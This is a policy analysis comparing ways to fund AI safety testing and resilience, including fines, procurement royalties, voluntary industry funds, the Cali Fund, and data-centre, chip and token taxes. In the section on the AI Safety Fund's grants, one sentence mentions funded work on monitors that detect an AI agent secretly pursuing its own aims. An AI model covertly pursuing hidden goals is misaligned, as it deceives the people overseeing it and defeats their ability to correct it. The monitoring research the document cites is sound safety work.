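New York's penalties are small by comparison. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million from a large frontier developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to report an incident and failing to follow the company's own safety framework. Lawmakers cut the maximums from the original $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The state can also charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement. The penalty clause doesn't specify where the money goes. Even if all of it went to safety work, it would take 29 maximum penalties against a single developer in one year to cover the $84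 million that IFP thinks CAISI needs.

### An income that depends on wrongdoing

Penalties arrive irregularly. A single $1.7 billion penalty on the bank Wells Fargo in December 2022 makes up about 45% of everything the CFPB's fund has collected. The fund's half-yearly allocations have ranged from $2.6 million in November 2013 to $1.9 billion ten years later.

Politics makes the income even less predictable. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the bureau collected $175.7 million from 24 defendants, nearly all of it before February. A new administration took office in January and cut back the bureau's enforcement, and in the remaining eight months only two more companies paid penalties, of $4 million and about $45,000. The change of administration would have forced a testing office that depended on such income to lay off its engineers.

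Large companies can also delay payment for years. The EU fined Google in 2018 for making phone makers install its apps, and the company paid only in 2026, after losing its last appeal. The bill was €4.6 billion with interest, according to The Next Web's *Google's record EU fine won't just punish Google*. If a fine on an AI developer took as long to collect, it would pay for research about eight years after the model that prompted the fine.

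A fund could smooth its income by saving. If it invested a $1.4 billion settlement and spent 4% a year, it would have $56 million to spend each year, two-thirds of IFP's estimate for CAISI, and might never need another penalty. But this would first require a very large settlement, and politicians would have to leave the money alone.

Saving would not solve the problem that successful enforcement reduces revenue:

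yearly income = violations × share that the enforcer catches × average penalty

Suppose developers commit 20 violations a year, and the enforcer catches half and fines each of those $3 million. The fund gets $30 million. If the legislature then triples the penalty and violations fall to four, with half still caught, the fund gets only $18 million. The law is preventing far more violations, but the fund has lost 40% of its income. The Next Web observes that a budget funded by fines depends on companies continuing to break the rules.

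The need for safety work doesn't fall in the same way. A developer that follows every rule can still release a model that helps somebody attack a hospital, and it would owe no penalty. Much resilience spending also has to come before the harm. For example, a disease laboratory funded by a lawsuit over an outbreak would open too late to help with that outbreak.

### When enforcers keep the money

If the enforcer keeps what it collects, it may start to choose cases for the money. Evidence on this comes mainly from American police, who in many states can keep property they seize from drug suspects.

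In *Entrepreneurial Police and Drug Enforcement Policy* (2000), the economists Brent Mast, Bruce Benson and David Rasmussen compared police forces in places where the law let them keep some of the property they seized with forces in places where it did not, adjusting statistically for other differences. Letting the police keep property raised drug arrests by about 18% and the share of drug offences among all arrests by about 20%, so the police had also moved effort away from other crimes. The comparison can't fully rule out that places already keen on drug enforcement were more likely to pass such laws.

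*Finders Keepers* (2007), by the economists Katherine Baicker and Mireille Jacobson, found that county governments responded to larger seizures by cutting their own contributions to police budgets. The police responded to what they gained after those cuts, not to the percentage set by law. This makes the incentive explanation more convincing, and it means a legislature can weaken the incentive without changing the law on seizures.

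An attorney general suing Meta has less room to invent violations than a police officer taking cash from a driver, because Meta can afford good lawyers and a judge or jury has to agree before it pays. The greater concern is which real violations an enforcer chooses to pursue. If an AI enforcement agency needed money, it might seek $3 million for each of ten missing documents instead of conducting one long investigation of a dangerous training run. In a settlement, it might accept a larger payment instead of an order to change how the company tests its models.

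Laroia and Slaiman report that state enforcers from Texas to the District of Columbia already fund a significant part of their operations with legal fees and settlements. They raise this as an obstacle to their plan, since an attorney general would have to give up money that the office now uses. It is also an argument for the plan, because sending the proceeds to an independent fund would remove the enforcer's direct gain. But the shared team of auditors would restore some of that gain, because enforcers would benefit from larger settlements if the fund paid for investigations that led to new lawsuits. It would be safer to pay the auditors from an ordinary state budget and use penalties only for education, research and grants.

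### A percentage of government purchases

A procurement royalty would give the fund a steadier income than penalties, because governments buy software every year, even when nobody breaks the law. The idea has much less support than digital resilience funds. No well-known proposal would fund AI safety through a royalty on public contracts. Laroia and Slaiman's plan covers only settlements, and the fee clause in the Great American AI Act draft would charge large developers and auditors whether or not they sell to the government.

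The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency, already collects a fee on public contracts. It negotiates long-term contracts, called schedules, from which other agencies can order at agreed prices. Suppliers include an Industrial Funding Fee of 0.75% in those prices and pass it on to the GSA after the sale. On a $1 million order, the supplier keeps $992,500 and sends the GSA $7,500. The fee pays for running the schedules, a service the ordering agencies use. A safety royalty could use the same invoices and sales reports, but Congress would have to pass a law to keep the proceeds out of the Treasury's general account.

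How much it would raise depends on what counts as AI. Federal accounts have no single line for AI purchases, but two Defense Department figures give an idea of the range. In June 2025 the department awarded OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million, and in July it announced agreements of the same size with Anthropic, Google and xAI. Its fiscal 2026 budget request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, most of it for drones and other uncrewed vehicles.

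| What the royalty covers | Value | Royalty at 0.75% | Royalty at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four agreements, at their maximum value | $800 million | $6 million | $24 million |
| The whole request for autonomous systems | $13.4 billion | $100.5 million | $402 million |

The first row is a one-time total for agreements that could run for more than a year. The government would need a rate of 10.5% to raise $84 million from them. The second row looks sufficient even at the GSA's rate, but it includes spending inside the department that would never pass through a contract. A fee on that row would also charge the makers of drones and boats for testing language models.

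Companies could also shrink a royalty by discounting their software heavily and earning their money on later contracts. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1, and a 0.75% royalty on that is less than a cent. To prevent this, the royalty would have to be based on the normal commercial price in such cases.

### Who bears a charge on the government's own suppliers

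A supplier that owes the government a 3% royalty on a contract can raise its price to cover it. Suppose a developer is willing to provide a service for $100 million. To keep that much after the royalty, it must charge about $103.1 million. The fund receives $3.1 million, but the agency buying the service pays $3.1 million more, so taxpayers finance the fund through the agency's budget.

Some suppliers would absorb part of the charge. A company with a fixed-price contract might be unable to raise its price until renewal, and a developer that badly wanted the government as a customer might accept a lower profit. But if every bidder owes the same 3%, competition gives none of them a reason to leave the charge out of its price. Large AI companies also have plenty of private customers, so they can turn down a government contract that pays below the market rate.

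The royalty therefore fails, at least in most cases, to make the AI industry pay. A better argument for it is that public agencies create risks when they use AI, and the royalty would make the heaviest users contribute most to safety. Revenue would also rise automatically with government use of AI. Congress could get the same result by setting aside 3% of federal AI spending for safety, which would be simpler and would make it obvious who was paying.

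### Repayment from products that sell

The other kind of royalty applies to products that public money helped to create. Israel has used it for decades. The Israel Innovation Authority, a government agency, gives companies grants that cover part of the cost of developing a new product. If the product sells, the company generally pays the agency 3% to 5% of the revenue until it has repaid the grant with interest. If the product fails, the company owes nothing. A company that moves the technology abroad may have to pay back several times the grant.

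Suppose a safety fund gave $2 million to a start-up that makes software for monitoring AI agents, and charged a 4% royalty on sales. With sales of $10 million a year, the start-up would pay $400,000 annually and repay the $2 million in five years, before interest. Most of that money would come from private customers, so the royalty would bring in funds from outside the government, unlike a surcharge on purchases.

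Grant repayments can't start a fund, because somebody has to pay for the grants first. They also can't sustain one alone, because a successful company repays only its own grant and the interest, which doesn't cover the losses on products that fail. If half the money went to products that never sold, the fund would recover about half of what it had spent, and only after several years.

Frontier developers would mostly escape this royalty, because they funded their models with private investment rather than government development grants. It would fall on small companies that took public money to make AI safer. Those that published a method for everybody to use would have no sales and owe nothing, but a fund that needed repayment would have reason to favour companies with something to sell over them. That would draw public money away from work that markets already neglect.

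## The view that no special charge is needed

Opponents of a dedicated charge agree that testing and resilience need funding but see no need for a new levy, royalty or windfall clause. Some would fund this work through general taxation, which already pays for most of what governments do to keep people safe. Others expect AI companies and charities to give enough voluntarily.

### Paying from general taxation

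The amount a levy raises does not necessarily match the amount of safety work a country needs. Under the compute levy in the earlier example, a developer that halved the compute it needed would cut its bill by more than 60%. The model would need as much testing as before, but the testers would lose most of their income. A levy can also raise too much. If it raised $1 billion in a boom year and the testing office could sensibly spend only $100 million, an earmarking law would let the government spend the other $900 million on weaker safety projects but not on other public needs, such as nurses.

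Supporters of general taxation also want parliaments to weigh AI against other risks. A legislature with one common budget can ask whether its next £65 million would save more lives if spent on disease surveillance, flood defences or safer roads than on AI. If it earmarks the money for AI, it makes that choice in advance and has to change the law to revise it.

Much resilience spending is hard to label as AI spending. A station that checks sewage for viruses will detect a new one whether someone designed it using AI or caught it from an animal. A health ministry would want the station even if frontier models did not exist, and any share of the cost it assigned to AI developers would be largely arbitrary.

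The economist James Buchanan made the classic argument for earmarking taxes in *The Economics of Earmarked Taxes* (1963). A voter who gets a single tax bill for everything cannot support one service and reject another. A separate tax for each service shows voters its price, so they can decide whether it is worth the money. This works well when the people who vote for a service also pay for it. An AI levy, however, would charge a few companies for protection that everybody gets. Voters would weigh their own benefit against a cost that seemed to fall on somebody else, so their votes would be a poor guide to how much protection is worth buying.

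### How a levy can leave spending unchanged

Earmarked money can also replace money the government would have spent anyway. Suppose a government spends $100 million a year on AI safety from general taxation and then introduces a levy that raises $60 million.

| | From general taxation | From the levy | Total for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the levy | $100 million | none | $100 million |
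| After the levy | $40 million | $60 million | $100 million |

Every dollar of the levy goes to AI safety, as the law requires, but AI safety gets no extra money because the finance ministry cuts its general funding for AI safety by the same amount. The ministry then has $60 million more for other things. An auditor who followed the levy money would find no fault, because the cut is in the general budget.

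The objection that a levy would merely replace existing public funding is much stronger in Britain than in the United States, because Britain has more funding to replace. If a levy brought CAISI the $84 million that IFP thinks it needs and Congress then withdrew its own $10 million, the office would still have several times its present budget. A levy that raised £90 million a year for Britain's AI Security Institute, roughly its expected budget, could replace all of its present funding and leave it no better off.

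The American figures are also a problem for supporters of general taxation, who want spending to follow need. IFP estimates that Congress has provided less than an eighth of what CAISI needs. Such shortfalls are not unique to AI. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), an account of a United Nations biodiversity summit, reports that developed countries missed their target of raising at least $20 billion a year for nature by 2025.

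One objection to a levy is that it would have to pass the same Congress. A legislature that will not appropriate $84 million for testing from a budget of trillions may not care enough about testing to tax powerful companies for it. But a levy has to pass only once, whereas an appropriation has to be approved every year, and a levy takes no money from programmes that other members want to protect. General taxation works well when a government already takes the problem seriously, as Britain's October package suggests, but it does little to protect the funding from a later government that does not.

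### What companies and charities already give

Supporters of voluntary funding can point to research it already pays for. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with several philanthropic donors. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page gives the fund's size as more than $10 million. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum has managed the fund since.

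The fund has made two rounds of grants. The second gave more than $5 million to 11 organisations, chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Apollo Research is building monitors that look for signs of an AI agent secretly pursuing its own aims, and Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. Earlier funding helped the nonprofit SecureBio develop its Virology Capabilities Test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes the test as a way to find out whether models could help malicious people do dangerous laboratory work.

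These projects are useful, and a public fund might well have chosen the same ones. But $10 million over three years is a little over $3 million a year, from donors that include some of the richest companies in the world. The Forum plans to use the remaining money for narrowly defined projects on urgent problems.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has far more. Its stake in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report from December, says the foundation approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and has paid out several hundred million dollars of it.

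Only part of this money is for AI safety. The foundation has promised $25 billion "in the years ahead" for AI resilience and disease research combined. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was completing more than $130 million in resilience grants in June 2026. The resilience programme covers biological defence, cyber defence, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Disease research has received more, including $100 million announced in April and more than $125 million for scientific datasets in September (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026, *Public Data for Health*).

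Even so, $130 million is over one and a half times IFP's yearly estimate for CAISI, and the OpenAI Foundation could afford to give that amount many times over. American law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their investment assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation does not count as a private foundation, but if the rule applied, it would have to give away more than $8 billion a year. The $1 billion it approved in eight months is about 0.6% of its assets.

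OpenAI promised another $1 billion in September 2026 to help defend essential services against cyberattacks, starting in the United States. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes the gift as AI tools, training and technical help. These may be valuable to a water company, but it cannot use them to hire an engineer or buy a product from one of OpenAI's rivals.

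Companies also give to research programmes that governments run. In February 2026 OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a grant programme led by Britain's AI Security Institute, bringing the total available to more than £27 million. The pledge is small next to the £200 million of free model use that OpenAI and Anthropic offered the new British biosecurity laboratory. Its advantages are that it is money rather than model use and that a public body leads the programme that spends it.

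### A fund that chooses the assessors

Voluntary contributions could also follow a fixed formula. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that frontier developers each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to an AI Assessment Fund. Capital spending is a company's investment in lasting assets such as data centres and chips. The fund would pay outside organisations to test the developers' models and examine their safety practices.

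The developers would have no say in which assessor examined them. This would answer Sexton's worry about auditors who depend on the companies they examine. The worry is acute here because many assessors are small and could not easily afford to lose a big client. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while it was supposed to be auditing Enron's accounts. Under their plan, an independent nonprofit would run the fund and set standards for assessors. It would reassign assessors to different companies after a set period, and assessors could use a protected channel to report attempts to interfere with their work.

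Koivula and Tlaie expected each large company to pay between $10 million and $50 million, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. Their arithmetic is right, but spending has since grown beyond those figures. The last three rows below use the midpoints of the 2026 forecasts the companies gave in February.

| Capital spending in a year | Amount | Contribution at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
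| Lowest figure in the 2025 proposal | $19 billion | $9.5 million |
| Highest figure in the 2025 proposal | $100 billion | $50 million |
| Meta, 2026 | $125 billion | $62.5 million |
| Alphabet, 2026 | $180 billion | $90 million |
| Amazon, 2026 | $200 billion | $100 million |

These three companies alone would contribute about $250 million, three times IFP's estimate for CAISI. The real figure would be lower, because the formula counts only spending on general-purpose AI, and the companies' spending also covers other things, such as Amazon's warehouses. If half the spending qualified, they would pay about $126 million.

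The formula works even less well for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent much of their computing. When Amazon builds a data centre and rents it to Anthropic, the capital spending appears in Amazon's accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore pay little, though their models are among those that most need assessing. Counting rent as well as construction would fix this, but the fund would then have to avoid charging for the same data centre twice.

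Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund by expanding its AI Safety Fund. They cite Meridian's role as a precedent for independent management, but that role lasted less than two years. Under a voluntary fund, a company could also refuse to open its models to an assessor it dislikes, or stop paying after a harsh report.

### The Cali Fund

The Cali Fund, a United Nations fund for nature, suggests a rate of payment that companies are free to ignore. Governments agreed to create it at a biodiversity summit in Colombia in 2024, and it opened in February 2025. Drug, cosmetics and biotechnology companies develop products using genetic data from plants, animals and microbes, which anyone can download from public databases. The fund asks these companies to pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue towards protecting nature. At least half of the money is for Indigenous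 peoples and local communities.

The fund's designers thought it might raise $1 billion a year. The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) reports that it had received $7,085 by October 2026. Three small companies had paid $5,000, $1,085 and $1,000, and two others had promised $3,571. The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report* (2026) gives the balance at the end of 2025 as $997, which was one company's $1,000 contribution plus $7 in interest, minus the office's $10 fee.

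British officials had tried to recruit large donors before the launch. Emails obtained by Dwyer (2025), in *Revealed*, show that officials asked the drug company AstraZeneca whether it would be among the first to contribute, so that others would follow. AstraZeneca replied that it was still working out its position. GSK, another large drug company, wanted more details before deciding. Dwyer estimates that, at the suggested rates, AstraZeneca might owe £41 million to £66 million a year and GSK £31 million to £35 million.

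The companies have objections besides the cost. An international drug industry association argues that the fund overlaps with existing law and is based on a misunderstanding of how researchers use genetic data. Companies also want safeguards on how the fund spends their money, and assurance that a country will not charge them again for the same data. A better design might attract more of them. But governments have done little to press the companies. In October 2026 the summit's president put forward a draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*. It would keep the suggested rates, set up a working group, and allow some early grants if the fund reached $150 million, which is more than 20,000 times what it had collected.

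The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI developers. The Cali Fund has to persuade thousands of companies in several industries, most of which the public never thinks about. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a refusal to pay would be easy to notice. AI companies and their charities have also already given far more than $7,085, though mostly in amounts they chose themselves. The AI Assessment Fund would ask Amazon for up to $100 million a year under a formula someone else wrote, which is much closer to what the Cali Fund asked of AstraZeneca.

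### Why others want compulsion

Supporters of compulsory charges regard the Cali Fund as a case of free riding, in which each company hopes to benefit from what the others pay. Suppose four AI developers can each put $20 million into shared safety research, and every dollar contributed is worth 40 cents to each of them. If all four pay, each gets $32 million of benefit and comes out $12 million ahead. A developer that refuses while the other three pay comes out $24 million ahead, twice as much, but if all four refuse for this reason, the research gets no money.

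A law that made all four companies pay would leave each $12 million better off than if none paid. Companies that want the research done therefore have some reason to support a compulsory charge, since it assures them that their rivals will pay too. Britain's gambling companies made voluntary payments for years before the country made them compulsory in 2025.

Donors can also leave when their interests change. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* reports that the expenses of OpenAI's nonprofit fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, after OpenAI moved its operations into a for-profit company. Most of that fall probably reflects research moving to the company rather than a cut in gifts to others. Still, the nonprofit gave away only $7.6 million in 2024, when OpenAI was already one of the best-known companies in the world. Almost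 all of the foundation's wealth is now a stake in OpenAI, so the foundation would have less to give if the company's value collapsed. Supporters of the windfall clause try to prevent withdrawal by making the promise binding, but ordinary gifts have no such protection.

The most serious worry is that donors influence what researchers study and what they conclude. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, found that studies of drugs and medical devices paid for by the manufacturer reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies did. An AI developer can have a similar effect through its choice of what to fund, without interfering with anybody's results. It can pay for tests it needs for its own releases, such as whether models help with biological weapons, and leave others to fund studies of whether developers keep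 their safety promises or should slow down.

The OpenAI Foundation's programme is broader than one would expect given this worry. It includes independent research on how AI affects young people, which could produce embarrassing findings about ChatGPT. But the foundation decides whether that research continues and would lose money if the findings hurt OpenAI's share price, and researchers who depended on its grants would know this.

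## How much each source would raise, and when

A fund with $1 billion a year could give CAISI the $84 million that IFP thinks it needs and have $916 million left. In a little over two years, the remainder could match the biological and cyber items in Britain's October package per person. A fund with $10 billion a year would spend less than 1% of its income on testing if it gave CAISI the same $84 million, so it would mostly be a resilience fund. The nearest comparison is the OpenAI Foundation's promise of $25 billion for AI resilience and disease research, which would last two and a half years at $10 billion a year.

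### The rate each source would need

The rate is each target divided by the yearly value of the taxed activity. NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ending 25 October 2026. Four such quarters would bring in $430.4 billion, so a 0.23% levy on chip sales would raise about $1 billion.

The figures for developers are rougher. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, and the table doubles this to allow for Anthropic and other frontier developers. Developers don't publish their spending on training, so the table's $20 billion is also an assumption, equal to the taxable part of about 36 runs like the $700 million one in the earlier example. For electricity, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that American data centres used 192 terawatt-hours,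 or 192 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh), in 2024.

| Base | Yearly amount | Date of the input | Rate for $1 billion | Rate for $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip sales (Nvidia) | $430.4 billion | Quarter to 25 October 2026, times four | 0.23% | 2.3% |
| Developers' revenue | $100 billion | November 2026, OpenAI's figure doubled | 1% | 10% |
| Training compute above a threshold | $20 billion | Assumed for 2026 | 5% | 50% |
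| Data-centre electricity | 192 billion kWh | 2024 | 0.52 cents per kWh | 5.2 cents per kWh |
| Four Defense Department AI agreements | $800 million at most | June and July 2025 | 125% | 1,250% |
| Defense request for autonomous systems | $13.4 billion | Fiscal 2026 | 7.5% | 75% |

Chip sales are by far the largest base for a levy. But Nvidia sells worldwide, and if an American levy reached only half of its sales, the rates would double to 0.46% and 4.6%. Including other companies' chips would lower the rates again.

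A levy on developers' revenue could easily meet the smaller target, but it would need a 10% rate to meet the larger one. Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo has proposed a surcharge on AI use at the same rate to help displaced workers, according to The AI Daily Brief. A levy on training compute would need a 50% rate, which is high enough to make many foreign sites attractive. Procurement royalties would not raise even $1 billion unless drone makers paid most of them.

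A low tax rate on revenue can take a large share of profit. The Cato Institute (2026) describes a model data centre with $220 million in revenue and a profit margin of 15%, or $33 million. A 3% tax on its revenue would cost $6.6 million, a fifth of its profit. Nvidia's net income is about 56% of its revenue, so a 2.3% tax on its revenue would take about 4% of its profit. For a developer that loses money, any tax on revenue adds to the loss.

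These sums are small for a national government. The US Congressional Budget Office expects corporate taxes to raise $404 billion in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*. The two targets equal about 0.25% and 2.5% of that amount. If AI made the economy grow quickly, existing taxes would raise $216 billion more in 2030, according to a Yale estimate in Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). Supporters of general taxation could reasonably ask for 5% of that gain, which would cover the larger target, but the money would also be wanted to reduce that year's deficit, forecast at $2.2 trillion.

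### Published estimates for AI taxes

Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a bill in August 2026 to tax data centres' electricity at 1 cent per kWh. Her office's *Rep. Salinas Introduces Bill to Tax Data Centers* (2026) projects that the tax would raise $1.76 billion a year from current electricity use. That implies that data centres use 176 billion kWh a year and would not use less because of the tax. The bill would split the money equally among five funds, for purposes such as housing and roads. If Congress added a sixth fund for AI safety, with an equal share, that fund would get about $293 million a year.

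The projection is probably too low, and estimates of the tax base vary widely. Smith and colleagues' figure for 2024 would give $1.92 billion. For 2025, E&E News' *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%* reports an estimate of 256 billion kWh, and McCarthy cites one of nearly 313 billion, which would give $3.1 billion. The base is also growing quickly. Smith and colleagues' main forecast for 2030 is 649 billion kWh, with a range of 521 billion to 843 billion. At 649 billion, a tax of 1.5 cents per kWh would raise almost $10 billion.

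Virginia's tax is already in force. Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) sets a rate of 1.1 cents per kWh from July 2026 to June 2028, with the first collection in September. Power companies add the tax to their existing bills, which helps to explain why collection could start so soon. The state keeps at most $600 million a year and refunds the rest, so Wingfield's *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) puts the maximum revenue at $1.2 billion over two years. By comparison, BDO's *Virginia Enacts Unprecedented Electricity Consumption Tax on Data Centers* reports that a sales-tax exemption saved data centres in the state $1.9 billion in fiscal 2025 alone. Lawmakers considered repealing the exemption and introduced the electricity tax as a compromise.

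Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wants to stop many AI data centres from deducting the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. Suppose a company spends $100 million on equipment that lasts five years, and the tax rate is 21%. Deducting everything at once saves it $21 million in the first year. If it has to spread the deduction evenly, it saves $4.2 million in each of the five years. The government therefore collects $16.8 million more in the first year but gives all of it back over the next four.

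Revenue from Warner's bill is also forecast to decline. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, estimate that it would raise $6.9 billion in 2027 but only $0.6 billion in 2033, and would lose money from 2034. The ten-year total is $29.9 billion, or $18.2 billion after allowing for lower income and payroll tax revenue in a slightly smaller economy. Before that allowance, the total could range from $17.5 billion to about $46.5 billion, depending on how many data centres do enough AI work to lose the deduction and how many earn an exemption for energy efficiency.

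This kind of income suits an endowment better than a yearly budget. The first four years would bring in $26 billion. Congress could invest that and spend 4% of it, about $1 billion, each year, though the general budget would have to absorb the later losses.

The investor Mark Cuban estimates that his proposed token tax would raise about $10 billion a year at the start, according to Cryptonewz's *Shark Tank Billionaire Mark Cuban Proposes Federal AI Token Tax*. The blogger ranbeer, in *Taxing the Machine*, gives the rate as less than 50 cents per million tokens and puts usage in late 2025 at about 1.5 quadrillion tokens a month. At 50 cents, the tax would raise $9 billion a year, close to Cuban's figure, but only if it covered every token and didn't reduce usage.

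With a smaller base, the result changes a good deal:

| Step | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|
| 18 quadrillion tokens at 50 cents per million | $9 billion |
| Half the tokens fall outside the tax, for example because the users are abroad | $4.5 billion |
| Customers buy 20% fewer of the remaining tokens | $3.6 billion |

Both reductions are assumptions, and growth in AI use since 2025 would push the total back up. But the tax would double the price of a model that costs 50 cents per million tokens, while adding only 5% to the price of one that costs $10. Customers of cheap models could switch to downloaded models that they run themselves, which Cuban would exempt.

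### Why some income would come late or not at all

A charge on profits would raise little from the leading developers for several years, because they still make losses. Even their first profits would bring in little, because American law lets a company use past losses to offset up to 80% of a later year's taxable profit. Suppose a developer loses $40 billion and then makes $20 billion in its first profitable year. It can deduct $16 billion and pay the 21% tax on the remaining $4 billion. The government gets $840 million instead of $4.2 billion, and the company still has $24 billion of losses to deduct in later years. Any windfall payments would start even later, because the illustrative brackets exempt the first $124 billion of profit.

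Penalties could arrive at any time, so the fund could not rely on them to meet a payroll. If there were a 10% chance each year of a $5 billion penalty, the size of Facebook's 2019 settlement, the fund would receive an average of $500 million a year. But it would have a 59% chance of receiving nothing in any given five-year period.

Faivre and Cen argue that an AI tax would provide "a steady source of revenue" for oversight. How steady would depend on what is taxed, and chip purchases are among the least steady options because companies buy many chips in order to expand. Smith and colleagues assume in their main forecast that AI chips last five years. Suppose a cloud company with 100,000 chips therefore replaces 20,000 a year and buys another 30,000 to expand. If it stops expanding, its purchases fall from 50,000 to 20,000, and a chip levy raises 60% less from it. An electricity tax would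 raise as much as before because the company still runs 100,000 chips.

A levy's income could vary widely with chip sales. NVIDIA reported quarterly data-centre revenue of $51.2 billion a year before the latest quarter, less than half the present figure. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports that the company forecasts 75% growth in the fiscal year that begins in early 2027. If chip sales rose 75% from their current pace, a levy of 0.23% would raise about $1.75 billion a year. If they fell back to last year's level, it would raise less than $500 million.

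Forecasts have been a poor guide so far. In late 2023, Morningstar projected that Nvidia's data-centre revenue would reach $100 billion in fiscal 2028. Nvidia has now earned more than that in one quarter of fiscal 2027. A legislature that had relied on the projection and set a 1% levy on this revenue to raise $1 billion a year would now be collecting $4.3 billion a year.

The next forecast of revenue from a levy on chip sales could be too high. The PHLX index of chip companies' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to the financial site 24/7 Wall St. Nvidia's shares fell about 13% after it announced record results, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026). Falling share prices could reduce the levy's revenue indirectly, because they make it harder for companies to raise money for new data centres, and those companies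 may then order fewer chips.

Developers' revenue can also fall short of forecasts. OpenAI's $50 billion was roughly unchanged from two months earlier. If a fund had counted on growth of 10% a month, its income from OpenAI would have been 17% below plan. The law would also have to define revenue carefully. Reports in September had put OpenAI's revenue at $70 billion, counting sales through partners in full. A 2% levy would raise $1.4 billion on that definition and $1 billion on the narrower one.

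### Saving for bad years

A fund can keep its spending steady by saving in good years. In the invented example below, a levy raises $3 billion over three years, but most of it arrives in the first two. Under a fixed budget, the fund spends $1 billion a year and keeps the rest in reserve. Under a three-year average, it spends the average of its income over the current year and the previous two. The example assumes that the fund starts with no savings and that the levy raised $0.6 billion and $0.7 billion in the two years before the example begins.

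| Year | Levy income | Spending, fixed budget | Reserve at year's end | Spending, three-year average | Reserve at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.4 billion | $1.0 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 2 | $1.2 billion | $1.0 billion | $0.6 billion | $1.1 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 3 | $0.4 billion | $1.0 billion | none | $1.0 billion | none |

Without a reserve, the fund would have to cut its spending by two-thirds in year 3, from $1.2 billion to $0.4 billion. Either rule prevents that, but only for one bad year. If income stayed at $0.4 billion in year 4, the fixed budget would be $600 million short, while the three-year average would fall to about $670 million and be roughly $270 million short. The average works better in a long slump because it lowers spending gradually, but a fixed budget gives a testing office more certainty until the money runs out.

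If the $0.4 billion year came first, the fund would have no savings to draw on, so it should either collect for a year or two before committing to large programmes or have the right to borrow from the treasury. It also needs permission to keep its surplus. Virginia instead refunds everything above $600 million to the data centres.

Instead of saving, a legislature could let the rate change, as Casar's AI tax would when unemployment rose. A safety levy's rate could rise whenever its base shrank, much as New York's assessments will if a large developer leaves. The companies would then pay a higher rate when their sales were falling, and would lobby hard against it.

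Combining sources would reduce the need for either remedy. If the fund drew half its income from chips and half from electricity, and the cloud company in the earlier example were typical of the industry, the fund's income would fall by 30% instead of 60% when the expansion ended.

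## Whether industry fees change how a regulator acts

A fee can raise enough money and still do harm if the companies that pay it gain influence over the regulator it funds. Critics of fee funding often point to three American agencies: the one that approves medicines, the one that supervised savings banks before the 2008 financial crisis, and the one that policed offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Only the savings-bank case is good evidence that depending on fees made a regulator lenient. The other two agencies failed, or may have failed, mostly for different reasons.

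### How money could bend a regulator

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) set out the classic economic theory of regulatory capture. Industries want favours from government, such as protection from new competitors, and offer politicians votes and campaign money in return. A few companies with a lot at stake can organise more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little. Sam Peltzman added in 1976 that politicians also lose votes if they favour an industry too much, so the industry gets less than it asks for.

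Neither economist's theory depends on industry fees. One of Stigler's main examples was state limits on truck weights, which had nothing to do with who paid the regulator. The question for AI is therefore whether fees add to the influence rich companies already have.

Industry fees could make a regulator more lenient if the companies paying them can threaten to leave. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) that an organisation gives way to whoever supplies a resource it can't replace. If so, a fee-funded regulator would be most lenient towards a company that pays a large share of its budget and can easily leave. It would have little reason to favour a company that pays 1% of the fees, or one that can't leave.

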